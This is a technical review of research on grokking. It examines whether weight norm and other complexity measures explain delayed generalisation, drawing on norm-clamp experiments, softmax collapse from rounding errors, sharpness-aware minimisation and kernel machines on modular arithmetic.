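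AdamW scales up small gradients, so the reward can matter despite its small size. With the optimiser's usual settings, once the gradient of the ordinary loss had vanished, the reward would enlarge a weight about four times as fast as weight decay shrinks it. The effect of the growth in norm on the outputs is less clear, because Golechha's text describes a cross-entropy loss but the list of settings gives squared error, and only cross-entropy rewards ever larger logits.

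Golechha's experiment supports the claim that late generalisation on handwritten digits does not require the weight norm to fall into a low range. Golechha's broader conclusion, that weight norm does not cause grokking, does not follow, because the norm could still affect how long the delay lasts. The experiment is also not a clear case of a rule replacing a table, since there is no known short rule for handwritten digits. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking outside algorithmic tasks is an artificial product of greatly enlarged initial weights. Golechha also trained a classifier on IMDb film reviews, but its norm fell as it generalised, so it is not another exception.

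### Three alternatives to the norm

Golechha proposed three other measures and found that they followed generalisation better than the norm did:

- **Activation sparsity** is the share of neuron outputs below a chosen threshold. It levelled off just before the digit network began to generalise.
- **Absolute weight entropy** is −Σ |w| ln |w|, summed over the weights. It fell sharply during generalisation, whether the norm was falling or rising.
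- **Approximate local circuit complexity** is the change in the network's output probabilities when a random 10% of a layer's weights become zero. A low value means that the outputs hardly depend on any particular weights.

The second measure fell in both digit runs, so it looks like the strongest candidate, but it depends on the scale of the weights. It is not a true entropy, because the absolute weights do not add up to 1. A weight of 0.3 contributes 0.36, a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.23, and a weight of 1 contributes nothing. Unlike effective rank, this measure can therefore fall because weights shrink or grow, without any change in how evenly they are spread.

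### A falling norm without the right answer

Notsawo and colleagues also studied sparse recovery, a problem in which weight decay lowers the norm but never leads to the right solution. The model has to find a list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few weighted sums of them. Each sum is a training example, and there are fewer sums than numbers, so many different lists fit the data exactly.

Suppose the true list is (3, 0) and the only training example is 2a₁ + a₂ = 6. The model starts at (10, 10). Gradient descent soon reaches the nearest list that fits, (0.4, 5.2), and a weak penalty then slowly moves the model among the lists that fit.

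| Stage | List | L2 norm | L1 norm | Distance from the true list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (10, 10) | 14.1 | 20 | 12.2 |
| Training example fitted | (0.4, 5.2) | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| End, with an L2 penalty | (2.4, 1.2) | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| End, with an L1 penalty | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With the L2 penalty, the norm halves and the error falls after the model has fitted its data, but the model stops at the wrong list. With the L1 penalty, the model reaches the same wrong list before the right one, so its L2 norm falls to 2.7 and then rises to 3 as its answer becomes correct.

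In the main experiment, a model had to recover a list of 100 unknown numbers, five of them nonzero, from 30 training examples. With a weak L1 penalty, the training error fell first and the model recovered the true list much later. With an L2 penalty and large initial weights, the error on the true list also dropped abruptly late in training, as the norm fell, but the model never recovered it. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding", a phrase they take from earlier work on linear models.

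An L2 penalty provably cannot do better in this model. It removes what remains of the initial weights, but it cannot supply the part of the target that the examples leave undetermined. If the 30 examples use random weights, that part averages 70% of the target's squared length. By contrast, removing the initial weights was enough in the ridge regression of Xu and colleagues.

Whether a falling L2 norm helps also depends on how the model represents the unknowns. Notsawo and colleagues wrote each unknown as a product of several weights. With more than two factors, large initial weights and a weak L2 penalty, the model recovered the sparse list after a delay. In this setup, a lower L2 norm of the weights does mean a sparser answer. If three weights multiply to a, their smallest possible sum of squares is 3|a|^(2/3), which favours lists with many zeros even more strongly than the L1 norm does.

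A late fall in norm, even with a sudden drop in error, is therefore not enough to conclude that a model has found the rule behind its data. These examples are simple models with no table and no algorithm, so they do not show that weight decay fails in modular addition.

### Norm curves that do not show when

A norm that falls in every run may still be a poor guide to when a network generalises. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers on handwritten digits, with initial weights eight times the usual size. They compared training sets of different sizes at each depth.

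The 12-layer network grokked when trained on 5,000 images. With 7,000 images, test accuracy first rose with training accuracy, then jumped again after the network had fitted the training set. Yet the norm curves for different amounts of data largely overlapped and fell smoothly, with no distinct feature at either jump.

Weight decay may account for most of the overlap. If it worked as in AdamW, the settings Fan and colleagues used would shrink a weight that received no other updates to 37% of its original size over the 100,000 steps, whatever the network was learning. If such weights made up most of the norm, the norm curve would mainly reflect how long the network had trained.

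Fan and colleagues suggest feature rank as a better indicator. It counts the independent directions in a layer's outputs across many inputs, ignoring those that are zero to within rounding error. In the runs that grokked, feature rank began to fall as test accuracy began to rise. But in the runs with two jumps, it fell from the start of training, rose during the first jump and fell again during the second. Feature rank is therefore informative about the late jump, but it does not always fall when generalisation improves.

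### Generalisation that later collapses

If low complexity went with generalisation, a network that stopped generalising should become more complex again. In their ungrokking experiments, Varma and colleagues made networks forget the rule by removing training data. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, kept the training set unchanged and trained for much longer. They call the resulting loss of generalisation **anti-grokking**.

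The main network was a version of the *Omnigrok* digit classifier trained without weight decay. After about 100,000 steps, test accuracy began to rise quickly, and it peaked around a million. By ten million steps it had fallen to about 50%, although the network still classified every training image correctly. The run used 64-bit arithmetic, so rounding error is an unlikely cause. A weight decay of 0.01 mostly prevented the collapse.

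The average test accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on addition mod 113 also collapsed, from 97% to 68%. The paper's abstract describes both collapses as a return to chance, but chance accuracy is 10% for digits and below 1% for addition.

Besides the norm and Golechha's three measures, Prakash and Martin recorded two of their own. The first, α, describes the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW for a weight matrix W. They fit a curve in which the number of eigenvalues of size x falls off as x^(−α), so a low α means that a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. In their theory, the ideal α is 2. For the second, they shuffled the entries of W at random, which destroys any pattern, and looked for **correlation traps**, which are eigenvalues that are still far too large for a random matrix.

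The table shows how the measures behaved in the digit network without weight decay.

| Measure | Before the collapse | During the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Rose | Kept rising |
| Activation sparsity | Rose, with a slight dip near peak test accuracy | Kept rising |
| Absolute weight entropy | Changed clearly as the network learned | Fell sharply |
| Local circuit complexity | Settled at a low value | Stayed low, with some noise at the end |
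| α, average of two layers | Fell from 4.0 to 2.9 | Fell to 1.1 |
| Correlation traps | None | About 7.5 in the first layer, 1 in the second |

Absolute weight entropy most clearly fails to track generalisation. Golechha had linked a sharp fall in it to generalisation, but it also fell sharply as the network stopped generalising. This may be because weights of large magnitude make the total strongly negative. After the collapse, one weight in the first layer was about −14.8, which alone contributes about −40 to the total, whereas no weight can contribute more than 0.37. Local circuit complexity also failed to track generalisation, staying low in a network that misclassified half the test images.

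The norm tracked generalisation better in another run, which began with weights four times their usual size instead of eight. It averaged 17.5 before the network grokked, 16.8 while it generalised and 27.6 during the collapse. A rise in norm can therefore accompany a loss of generalisation, but in the main run the norm also rose while generalisation improved.

Correlation traps gave the clearest signal, though they are closely related to the size of individual weights. Prakash and Martin prove that a single sufficiently large weight creates a trap, because shuffling moves the weight without shrinking it. It is less certain when the first trap appears. An earlier version of the study, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025), lists one trap in each layer at peak test accuracy, while the later version lists none.

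It is unclear whether a table replaced the mechanism in the addition network. The same three frequencies were the strongest in the embedding before grokking, at the peak and after the collapse. Their share of the embedding's total power rose from 28% to 89% and then fell to 12%, but the matching waves in the logits became stronger, with the largest growing nearly 50-fold in power. The mechanism may have survived while other components of the embedding grew. If so, the embedding became less orderly as generalisation declined, which fits the view that complexity tracks generalisation.

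### Grokking without gradient descent

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced a late jump in test accuracy with a kernel machine, which is not a neural network and predicts by comparing inputs with its training examples. With fixed features, the machine would need a large fraction of the table as training data, but they let the features change.

For addition mod 61, each input is a list of 122 entries, with a 1 marking the first number, another marking the second, and zeros elsewhere. A 122 × 122 matrix M determines how the machine measures similarity. In one version, the similarity of inputs x and x′ is (xᵀMx′)². The algorithm, called a **recursive feature machine**, works as follows:

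1. Begin with M as the identity matrix, which treats every symbol alike.
2. Solve a set of linear equations for the coefficients that reproduce every training answer exactly.
3. At each training example, find how steeply the outputs change with each input entry. Multiply these slopes together in pairs and average the products over the examples and outputs, which gives a new 122 × 122 matrix.
4. Take the square root of this matrix as the new M, and return to step 2.

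Step 3 strengthens the combinations of input entries that the current solution depends on most. The machine uses no gradient descent or weight decay, and its training loss is zero at every iteration. Test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly changed for about eight iterations, then accuracy rose to 100% within a few more.

Only M carries over from one iteration to the next. Over the iterations, stripes of nearly equal entries appeared in the block of M that relates the first number to the second. The stripes wrapped round at the edges, and a block with this pattern is called circulant. A circulant matrix acts on waves by rescaling each one, which connects these features to the rotation method that neural networks learn. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features computes modular subtraction through waves, although the proof uses the full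 table and a separate matrix for each answer.

They also tested whether the stripes matter by giving an ordinary kernel machine a *random* circulant matrix from the start. It outperformed the machines that had to learn their features. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs when their inputs were transformed by such a matrix. Networks with the usual inputs had not done so after 3,000.

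Mallinar and colleagues tracked the change with two measures. *Circulant deviation* is the variation along the stripes, relative to the size of the block, and is zero for a perfect circulant. *AGOP alignment* is the similarity between the current matrix from step 3 and the machine's final one. Both improved steadily while test loss was still flat. Neither is a norm or a description length, so the experiment does not directly show that complexity fell.

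A finished M of the form Mallinar and colleagues describe takes only 63 numbers to specify, compared with 7,503 for an arbitrary symmetric matrix of that size. A compressor that exploits stripes would therefore give it a low complexity, but one that exploits low rank might not, since they point out that these features are not low-rank.

But M is simplest at the start, when it is the identity matrix and the machine only memorises. Its description presumably gets longer as M picks up irregularities from the random choice of training pairs, then shorter as the stripes emerge. The machine also keeps a full set of coefficients for its training examples throughout, and it generalises because M changes how it uses those examples.

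### Whether a better measure would have fallen

One could defend the link between complexity and grokking by arguing that these experiments used the wrong measure. The L2 norm rose in Notsawo and colleagues' addition network, but their theory implies that the L1 norm should fall. No falling norm was recorded for the recursive feature machine, but its features became more regular. This defence is reasonable because measures of complexity need not all move together, but researchers who choose a measure after seeing the result can make it fit almost anything.

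AGOP alignment is a simple example. It compares each stage of training with the final one, so it ends at its maximum in every run, even if the network only ever memorises. Reaching the maximum is therefore uninformative, though the steady rise before test loss moves is informative about timing. Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge that the measure tracks progress after the fact.

Under some definitions, complexity falls automatically when a network generalises. Suppose complexity means the Kolmogorov complexity of the network's answers to every pair. Once all the answers are correct, they are the addition table, and their complexity is a few hundred bits. If the earlier wrong answers were irregular, complexity was higher before, so it must fall when the network generalises fully, no matter how the network does so or what happens to its weights. Under this definition, the fall in complexity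 restates the rise in test accuracy and cannot explain it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Restricted and excluded loss work this way. This is a valid way to find when a known mechanism formed, but it doesn't test whether networks generalise by becoming simpler. To test that, researchers have to choose the measure and its settings before training, without using the held-out answers or the final weights. They also have to include runs that never generalise, because a fall in the measure during those runs would count against that explanation.

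The theory of Notsawo and colleagues meets most of this standard. It predicts that a weak penalty will produce late generalisation if the target is the solution with the smallest value of the penalised quantity, and that the delay will be inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty. They tested it on sparse lists with the L1 norm and on low-rank matrices with the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. These tests could have contradicted the theory. Mismatched penalties did not work, and an L1 penalty recovered a low-rank matrix only when the matrix was also extremely sparse. However, one has to know what is simple about the target before choosing the penalty. On modular addition the L1, L2 and nuclear norms all produced grokking, so the experiment does not show which of them is the right measure.

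In the 2025 version of their study, Prakash and Martin treated a fall in α below 2 as the sign of collapse. When they added the transformer in 2026, its average α rose from 2.0 to 3.9 during the collapse, and they widened the criterion to a deviation from 2 in either direction. The new criterion covers both networks, but they adopted it after the transformer result. It also does not separate the collapsed transformer from the one that had yet to grok, whose average α was 4.1.

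Researchers can fix some measures in advance. In Lin and Wang's task of judging whether two numbers are both odd or both even, the correct answers form a known checkerboard over a 48 × 48 grid. Lin and Wang could therefore separate the rule from everything else in the network's outputs without examining a fully trained network. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that need no knowledge of the task's structure. It reports that these measures reveal hidden progress on sparse parity and modular addition, though they are harder to relate to the algorithm.

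Compressed size could be tested in the same way by applying the procedure DeMoss and colleagues have already specified, unchanged, to a network that generalises while its norm rises and to one that collapses after grokking. If the compressed files did not shrink for the first network, or kept shrinking for the second, compressed size would fail to track generalisation in that case, even if another measure succeeded.

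## Experiments that change complexity directly

Varying weight decay cannot show that a lower weight norm causes grokking, because weight decay changes several things at once. It limits the logits, so the training loss and its gradients do not vanish as quickly. It also makes each training step larger relative to the weights and removes what remains of the random initial weights. Any of these could make grokking happen earlier. The effect of the regulariser that DeMoss and colleagues designed is even harder to interpret, since it combines weight decay with noise and a rank penalty.

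A better experiment changes a network's measured complexity directly and keeps everything else the same. The networks being compared need the same initial weights, training pairs, learning rate and weight decay, and the same training up to the intervention. A control network should also undergo the same procedure with its measured complexity left at its usual value, in case the procedure itself disturbs training.

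An intervention can affect whether an algorithm replaces the memorised table, when it does so, or which algorithm forms. If raising a complexity measure only lengthens the delay before generalisation, it affects the timing but not the outcome. In short runs, a very long delay is hard to distinguish from a permanent failure to generalise.

### Holding the weight norm constant

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports a matched experiment on weight norm that uses a **norm clamp**, which rescales all the weights by a common factor after every training step to keep their norm at a chosen value.

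The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the pairs for addition mod 59, using AdamW and a weight decay of 1. Without a clamp, the norm rose during memorisation and then fell, and was about 54.6 when test accuracy reached 90%. In the clamped runs, the researchers let the network memorise its training pairs, then held its norm at 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 or 1.30 times 54.6 for up to 30,000 steps. They used 16 seeds, and each seed had the same initial weights and training pairs in every condition.

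The table gives the median number of steps to reach 90% test accuracy.

| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (0.85 times usual) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 (1.00) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (1.15) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (1.30) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

Networks generalised at all four norms, so they did not need a falling norm, or any particular norm within this range. But the norm strongly affected the delay. At a learning rate of 0.001, networks held at a norm of 71.0 took 19 times as long to generalise as those held at 46.4. The repeated rescaling does not explain this difference, because networks held at their usual norm took about as long as unclamped ones.

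At a learning rate of 0.001, networks held at a norm of 71.0 typically took well over 20,000 steps to grok. The researchers had earlier concluded from runs limited to 20,000 steps that a high norm prevents grokking. When they extended the runs to 30,000 steps, at least 12 of the 16 networks grokked at every learning rate. A high norm in this range therefore delays generalisation but does not prevent it.

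### The delay law and its limits

The researchers describe the delay with an exponential law,

time to grok ∝ e^(αr),

where r is the held norm divided by the usual norm at grokking. In a finer sweep, with r rising in steps of 0.05, α was 7.64 and the law fitted well from 0.85 to 1.25 (R² = 0.994). Raising r by 0.1 therefore roughly doubles the delay. At 1.30 the networks grokked in about 70% of the time the law predicts, so the delay was still growing, but more slowly.

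The same law held for moduli 41, 53 and 71, with α between about 7.1 and 7.9. It failed at low norm for the smallest modulus, 31. Networks held at 0.85 times their usual norm memorised the training pairs, but their test accuracy rose only slowly and they did not grok in the time allowed. The researchers suggest that the norm was too small for the mechanism to form efficiently. Too low a norm may therefore prevent a network from generalising, or at least from doing so in a practical time.

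The law also fits less well at high learning rates. Successive increases of 0.15 in r multiplied the delay by 2.7, 3.3 and 2.1 at a learning rate of 0.001, but by 2.1, 6.4 and 2.1 at 0.008. The curves for different learning rates are therefore only roughly parallel, though the researchers call them nearly parallel.

Nobody has derived the exponential from theory. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, by several of the same researchers, derives a different law for unclamped training. Like *Omnigrok*, it treats the delay as the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights, in this case from the norm of the table to the norm of the mechanism. The delay is then proportional to

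ln(table norm² / mechanism norm²) / (ηλ).

With ηλ = 0.001 and a ratio of 7.5, for example, this is about 2,000 steps, up to a constant. Under the theory, any delay also requires a gap between the two norms. A long delay remains even when the clamp stops the norm from shrinking, so the time spent shrinking cannot be the only source of delay. This does not formally contradict the theorem, which covers ordinary training with weight decay.

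### A single rescaling, and LayerNorm

The researchers rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual norm, and then let training continue freely. The median time to grok stayed within about 15% of that of untouched networks, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. When they held the norm constant instead, the delay varied by a factor of 7.3 over the narrower range from 0.90 to 1.15.

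Starting with small weights did not help either, because their norm grew back. In *Omnigrok*, by contrast, a network that started at half the usual norm generalised quickly. That network was learning to imitate another network, so its norm may have been less prone to grow back.

The effect of the norm also depends on LayerNorm, which rescales a network's internal vectors to a standard size. If LayerNorm comes after a layer, increasing that layer's weights has little effect on the network's output. In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied considerably with the learning rate and the amount of training data. Only the norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last LayerNorm and sets the size of the logits, stayed nearly constant. Clamping any one group of weights changed the delay by a factor of about 2 at most.

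Without LayerNorm, the same kind of transformer was even more sensitive to its norm than the simpler network. It took a median of 718 steps to grok at 0.85 times the usual norm, 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15. The delay again grew exponentially with the norm, with α about 15.

### Why the mechanism can still win at constant norm

Circuit efficiency can favour the mechanism even when the norm cannot fall. In ordinary training, replacing the table with a more efficient mechanism lets the network produce the same logits with a smaller norm. When the norm is clamped, the same replacement produces larger logits instead, which lowers the training loss.

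The simple model of Varma and colleagues gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose logits grow as the cube of the norm, the table needs twice the norm that the mechanism does to produce logits of a standard size, and the squared norm is fixed at 16. The logits are then 8 times the standard size if the table uses all of the norm, and 64 times if the mechanism does. Moving squared norm from the table to the mechanism increases the total logits only after the mechanism has more than about 1.5% of it, because a very small circuit contributes almost nothing. Some other process has to build the mechanism up to that point, which could account for part of the delay.

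Weight decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor, and the clamp immediately scales them back up. The only remaining effect is a change of about 0.1% in the size of each step when ηλ is 0.001, so these networks generalised with almost no pressure from weight decay. Weight decay of this kind therefore acts almost entirely through the total norm and the things that change with it.

One of those things is the size of the logits. The network has three weight matrices in a row, so multiplying the norm by 1.30 multiplies the logits by roughly 2.2 if the weights otherwise stay the same. A network with larger logits has a lower training loss, so improving its solution reduces the loss by less. This could explain why a high norm delays grokking, although AdamW partly compensates for small gradients. The LayerNorm result fits this explanation, since the norm matters much less when it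 does not set the size of the outputs. An experiment by Kumar and colleagues fits it too, since they lengthened the delay by multiplying a network's output by a constant, without changing its initial norm. The clamp is good evidence that the norm affects timing, but the norm may do so by changing the logits.

The researchers state two limits. First, the faster grokking at low norm looks the same as the effect of stronger regularisation. Unclamped networks trained with weight decays from 1 to 8 fell on the same curve of norm against delay as the networks held at a low norm. Second, the researchers did not manipulate the circuits. Waves became more prominent in the embedding as the norm fell in unclamped training, but this does not establish that the falling norm produced them.

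The claim that regularisation cannot reproduce the slow, high-norm runs is weaker. The researchers argue that no weight decay setting makes a network grok at a norm of 63 to 71, but they only compared settings of 1 or higher, and their unclamped runs with a weight decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63. A weaker weight decay may therefore reach at least some of the same states, as they found it does in sparse parity.

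### The effective learning rate

A training step of a given length has less effect when the weights are large. A step of length 0.5 is 1% of a weight norm of 50, but only 0.5% of a weight norm of 100. The **effective learning rate** corrects for this. For Adam and similar optimisers, it is the learning rate divided by the norm, and for plain gradient descent it is the learning rate divided by the squared norm. The correction is exact only for networks whose outputs stay the same when all their weights are scaled up by the same factor.

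Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that this ratio drives grokking, rather than the norm by itself. They trained a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm on 20% of the pairs for addition mod 117, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They let the norm change freely in half the experiment and periodically rescaled the weights to their initial norm in the other half. The rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently, whereas the others needed strong weight decay to do the same.

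This agrees with the clamp study's finding that the norm does not have to fall. It does not rule out an effect of the norm's level, because Lyle and colleagues always returned the weights to their initial norm and did not compare different levels.

The clamp study tested this directly by varying the norm and the learning rate separately. Networks held at a norm of 71.0 with a learning rate of 0.008 had about five times the effective learning rate of networks held at 46.4 with a learning rate of 0.001. The networks at 71.0 took 11 times as long to grok, although they should have grokked sooner if the effective learning rate alone set the delay. The effective learning rate therefore cannot be the main explanation for the norm's effect in this network.

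That answer does not extend to every network. The clamped network's outputs grow with its weights, so the effective learning rate describes it poorly. The effective learning rate is more meaningful in transformers with LayerNorm, but the clamp had only a weak effect in them. In addition, the lowest learning rate in the clamp study was 0.001, which was too low for grokking in another of Lyle and colleagues' experiments. They trained a transformer with LayerNorm at a low learning rate for up to several hundred thousand steps, and it did not grok. Raising the rate to 0.01 then produced grokking regardless of when they raised it, but raising it to 0.001 did not.

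Large steps are not always enough. When Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm to their first experiment, the networks with a constant norm failed completely. They attribute this to LayerNorm enlarging the inputs to attention, which makes the attention pattern too sharp to train easily. Applying weight decay to LayerNorm's scaling parameters solved the problem. A constraint on the norm can therefore determine whether a particular architecture generalises, for reasons that have little to do with the relative complexity of a table and a mechanism.

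### Changing the representation at a matched norm

Truong and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the clamp study, attribute grokking to the entropy of a network's internal vectors, which they had found falls beforehand. To keep it from falling, they replaced 10% of each training example's internal vector with the vector of another example. Grokking normally took an average of 14,360 steps, and this change delayed it by about 5,000. In another 30 runs, they also rescaled the weights so that the norm changed as it does in normal training. Of these runs, 28 grokked, about 8,300 steps later than normal.

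The researchers conclude that the fall in entropy, not the norm, mainly drives generalisation. Their experiment shows that something other than the norm can change the delay. It does not rule out an effect of the norm, which they matched and did not vary. It also does not isolate entropy, because mixing in part of another example, which usually has a different answer, makes the training task harder too. The result is compatible with the clamp study if both the norm and the mixing affect timing.

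### Rounding errors that stop learning

Without weight decay, a network may fail to grok because of rounding errors. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* traces this to softmax, the formula that converts logits into probabilities. For a correctly answered example, softmax sums 1 for the correct answer and a small number for each wrong answer. The small numbers shrink as the correct logit grows relative to the others. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and the correct logit receives no gradient. The paper calls this **softmax collapse**.

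Networks run into this problem because training keeps enlarging the logits even after the network gets every training example right. The researchers found that the gradient then points largely along the existing weights, so each step mainly scales the weights up.

In one experiment, researchers trained perceptrons on addition mod 113 without weight decay and counted the examples affected by collapse. With a moderately large training set, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when collapse set in. More precise arithmetic delayed the collapse. In a separate run that was generalising normally, they blocked the gradient to the correct logits from epoch 6,000, and test accuracy stopped improving.

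The researchers also tested ways to prevent collapse:

- **StableMax** replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. Perceptrons trained on 40% of the pairs, which otherwise stayed at chance, then grokked without weight decay while their norm rose substantially.
- **⊥Grad** removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights. A transformer learning subtraction mod 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial phase of memorisation.
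- A penalty on the size of the logits also produced grokking without weight decay.

When ⊥Grad is used with plain gradient descent, each step is at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras's theorem it can only increase their norm. The network still generalised almost at once. Stopping it from increasing its logits just by scaling up its weights seems to matter more here than reducing the norm.

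StableMax changes the loss as well as avoiding the rounding error, so it doesn't fully isolate the error's effect. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, repaired the calculation without changing the loss, by keeping the small numbers separate and never adding them directly to 1. They also explain why the error causes sudden spikes in the training loss. While the gradients are almost zero, Adam reduces its estimate of their usual size. When the missing gradients return, Adam divides them by this tiny estimate and takes a huge step.

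For addition mod 31 with a weight decay of 1, the repaired softmax made all five networks grok faster and raised average final test accuracy from 94% to 100%. StableMax reached 97%. Without weight decay, a network learning a² + b² mod 97 reached 61% test accuracy before a spike cut it to 23%. With the repaired softmax, test accuracy rose smoothly to 85%.

Rounding errors can therefore affect both the timing and the outcome. But the network without weight decay was already generalising before the spike and did not reach 100% even after the repair, so this is weaker evidence than a run in which exact arithmetic alone turns complete failure into grokking. The main evidence for that effect still comes from StableMax and the other changes to training.

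Rounding may also have contributed to the long delays in the clamp study. In 32-bit arithmetic, collapse begins when the correct answer leads all the wrong answers combined by about 16.6. Barron and colleagues found that this lead settles at about 18 with a weight decay of 1 and Adam's usual settings. The clamped networks used the same weight decay and the same relevant Adam setting, and a higher norm makes it easier to reach a large lead. Repeating the clamp with the repaired softmax would show how much of the delay remains.

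### Flat solutions without weight decay

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested whether training a network towards flatter solutions is enough to make it grok. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Harwani used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM estimates which small change to the weights would raise the loss most, then updates the original weights using the gradient at the changed weights. The search radius limits the size of this change, and a larger radius gives a stronger push towards flat solutions.

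The experiment used transformers with one or two layers, addition mod 97 and mod 113, five seeds and nine search radii.

| Training | Runs | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither SAM nor weight decay | 20 | 0 |
| SAM alone | 180 | 0 |
| Weight decay, with or without SAM | 200 | 198 |

SAM alone generally produced the flattest solutions, but none of those networks grokked. When Harwani combined SAM with weight decay, the networks usually grokked sooner than with weight decay alone. The largest speedup was about fourfold, from an average of 11,169 epochs to 2,798. SAM computes the gradient twice per step, so in that case total computation fell by only about half.

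Flatness may still be enough in some cases. All the networks trained with SAM alone lacked weight decay, so softmax collapse might have stopped them from learning. Training with SAM and the repaired softmax would test this.

Low curvature is also a doubtful sign of simplicity here, because very large logits alone can keep the loss near zero when the weights change slightly. Even without SAM, one-layer networks trained without weight decay were flatter than those trained with it. Part of the measured flatness may reflect confidence in the training answers.

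Some of the failed networks did more than memorise. Average test accuracy in the groups trained with SAM alone ranged from about 28% to 45%, while chance is about 1%. Many groups scored close to 30%. The effect Merrill and colleagues found would produce such scores if 30% of the test pairs appeared in reverse in the training set, but Harwani describes a split that should prevent this overlap, so the reason for the scores is unclear. The higher averages suggest that some networks had partly generalised.

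Harwani also builds a case where a table and a mechanism are equally flat but have different norms. The inputs are lists of 1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of the first two entries. The table uses one neuron for each training example, while the simplest mechanism uses one for each of the four possible patterns of those two entries. For lists of ten entries, with one choice of scale, the trace of the Hessian is 12 for both. The squared norm is 92 per training example for the table, but 16 in total for the mechanism.

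The table and the mechanism are equally flat, but their local learning coefficients differ. With 100 training examples, the table's coefficient is 50, because each example restricts the weights in its own direction. The mechanism's is at most 18, because examples share neurons. The construction therefore counts against using the trace to tell a table from a mechanism, but not against using the local learning coefficient.

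### Which mechanism forms

These experiments reveal much less about which mechanism a network learns. In the clamp study, a network counted as having grokked when it reached 90% test accuracy. Networks held at norms of 46.4 and 71.0 could both reach that accuracy while using different numbers of frequencies or retaining different amounts of the memorised table. Measuring restricted and excluded loss on the clamped networks would show whether the norm changes the mechanism as well as the delay.

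Some evidence suggests that the familiar mechanism does not depend on weight decay. In a perceptron that grokked with StableMax and no weight decay, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* reports output weights concentrated on a few frequencies, much as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. The researchers call this result very superficial, and it cannot distinguish the Clock method from the Pizza method. Zhong and colleagues switched networks between those two methods by changing attention strength and width, not by controlling a measure of complexity.
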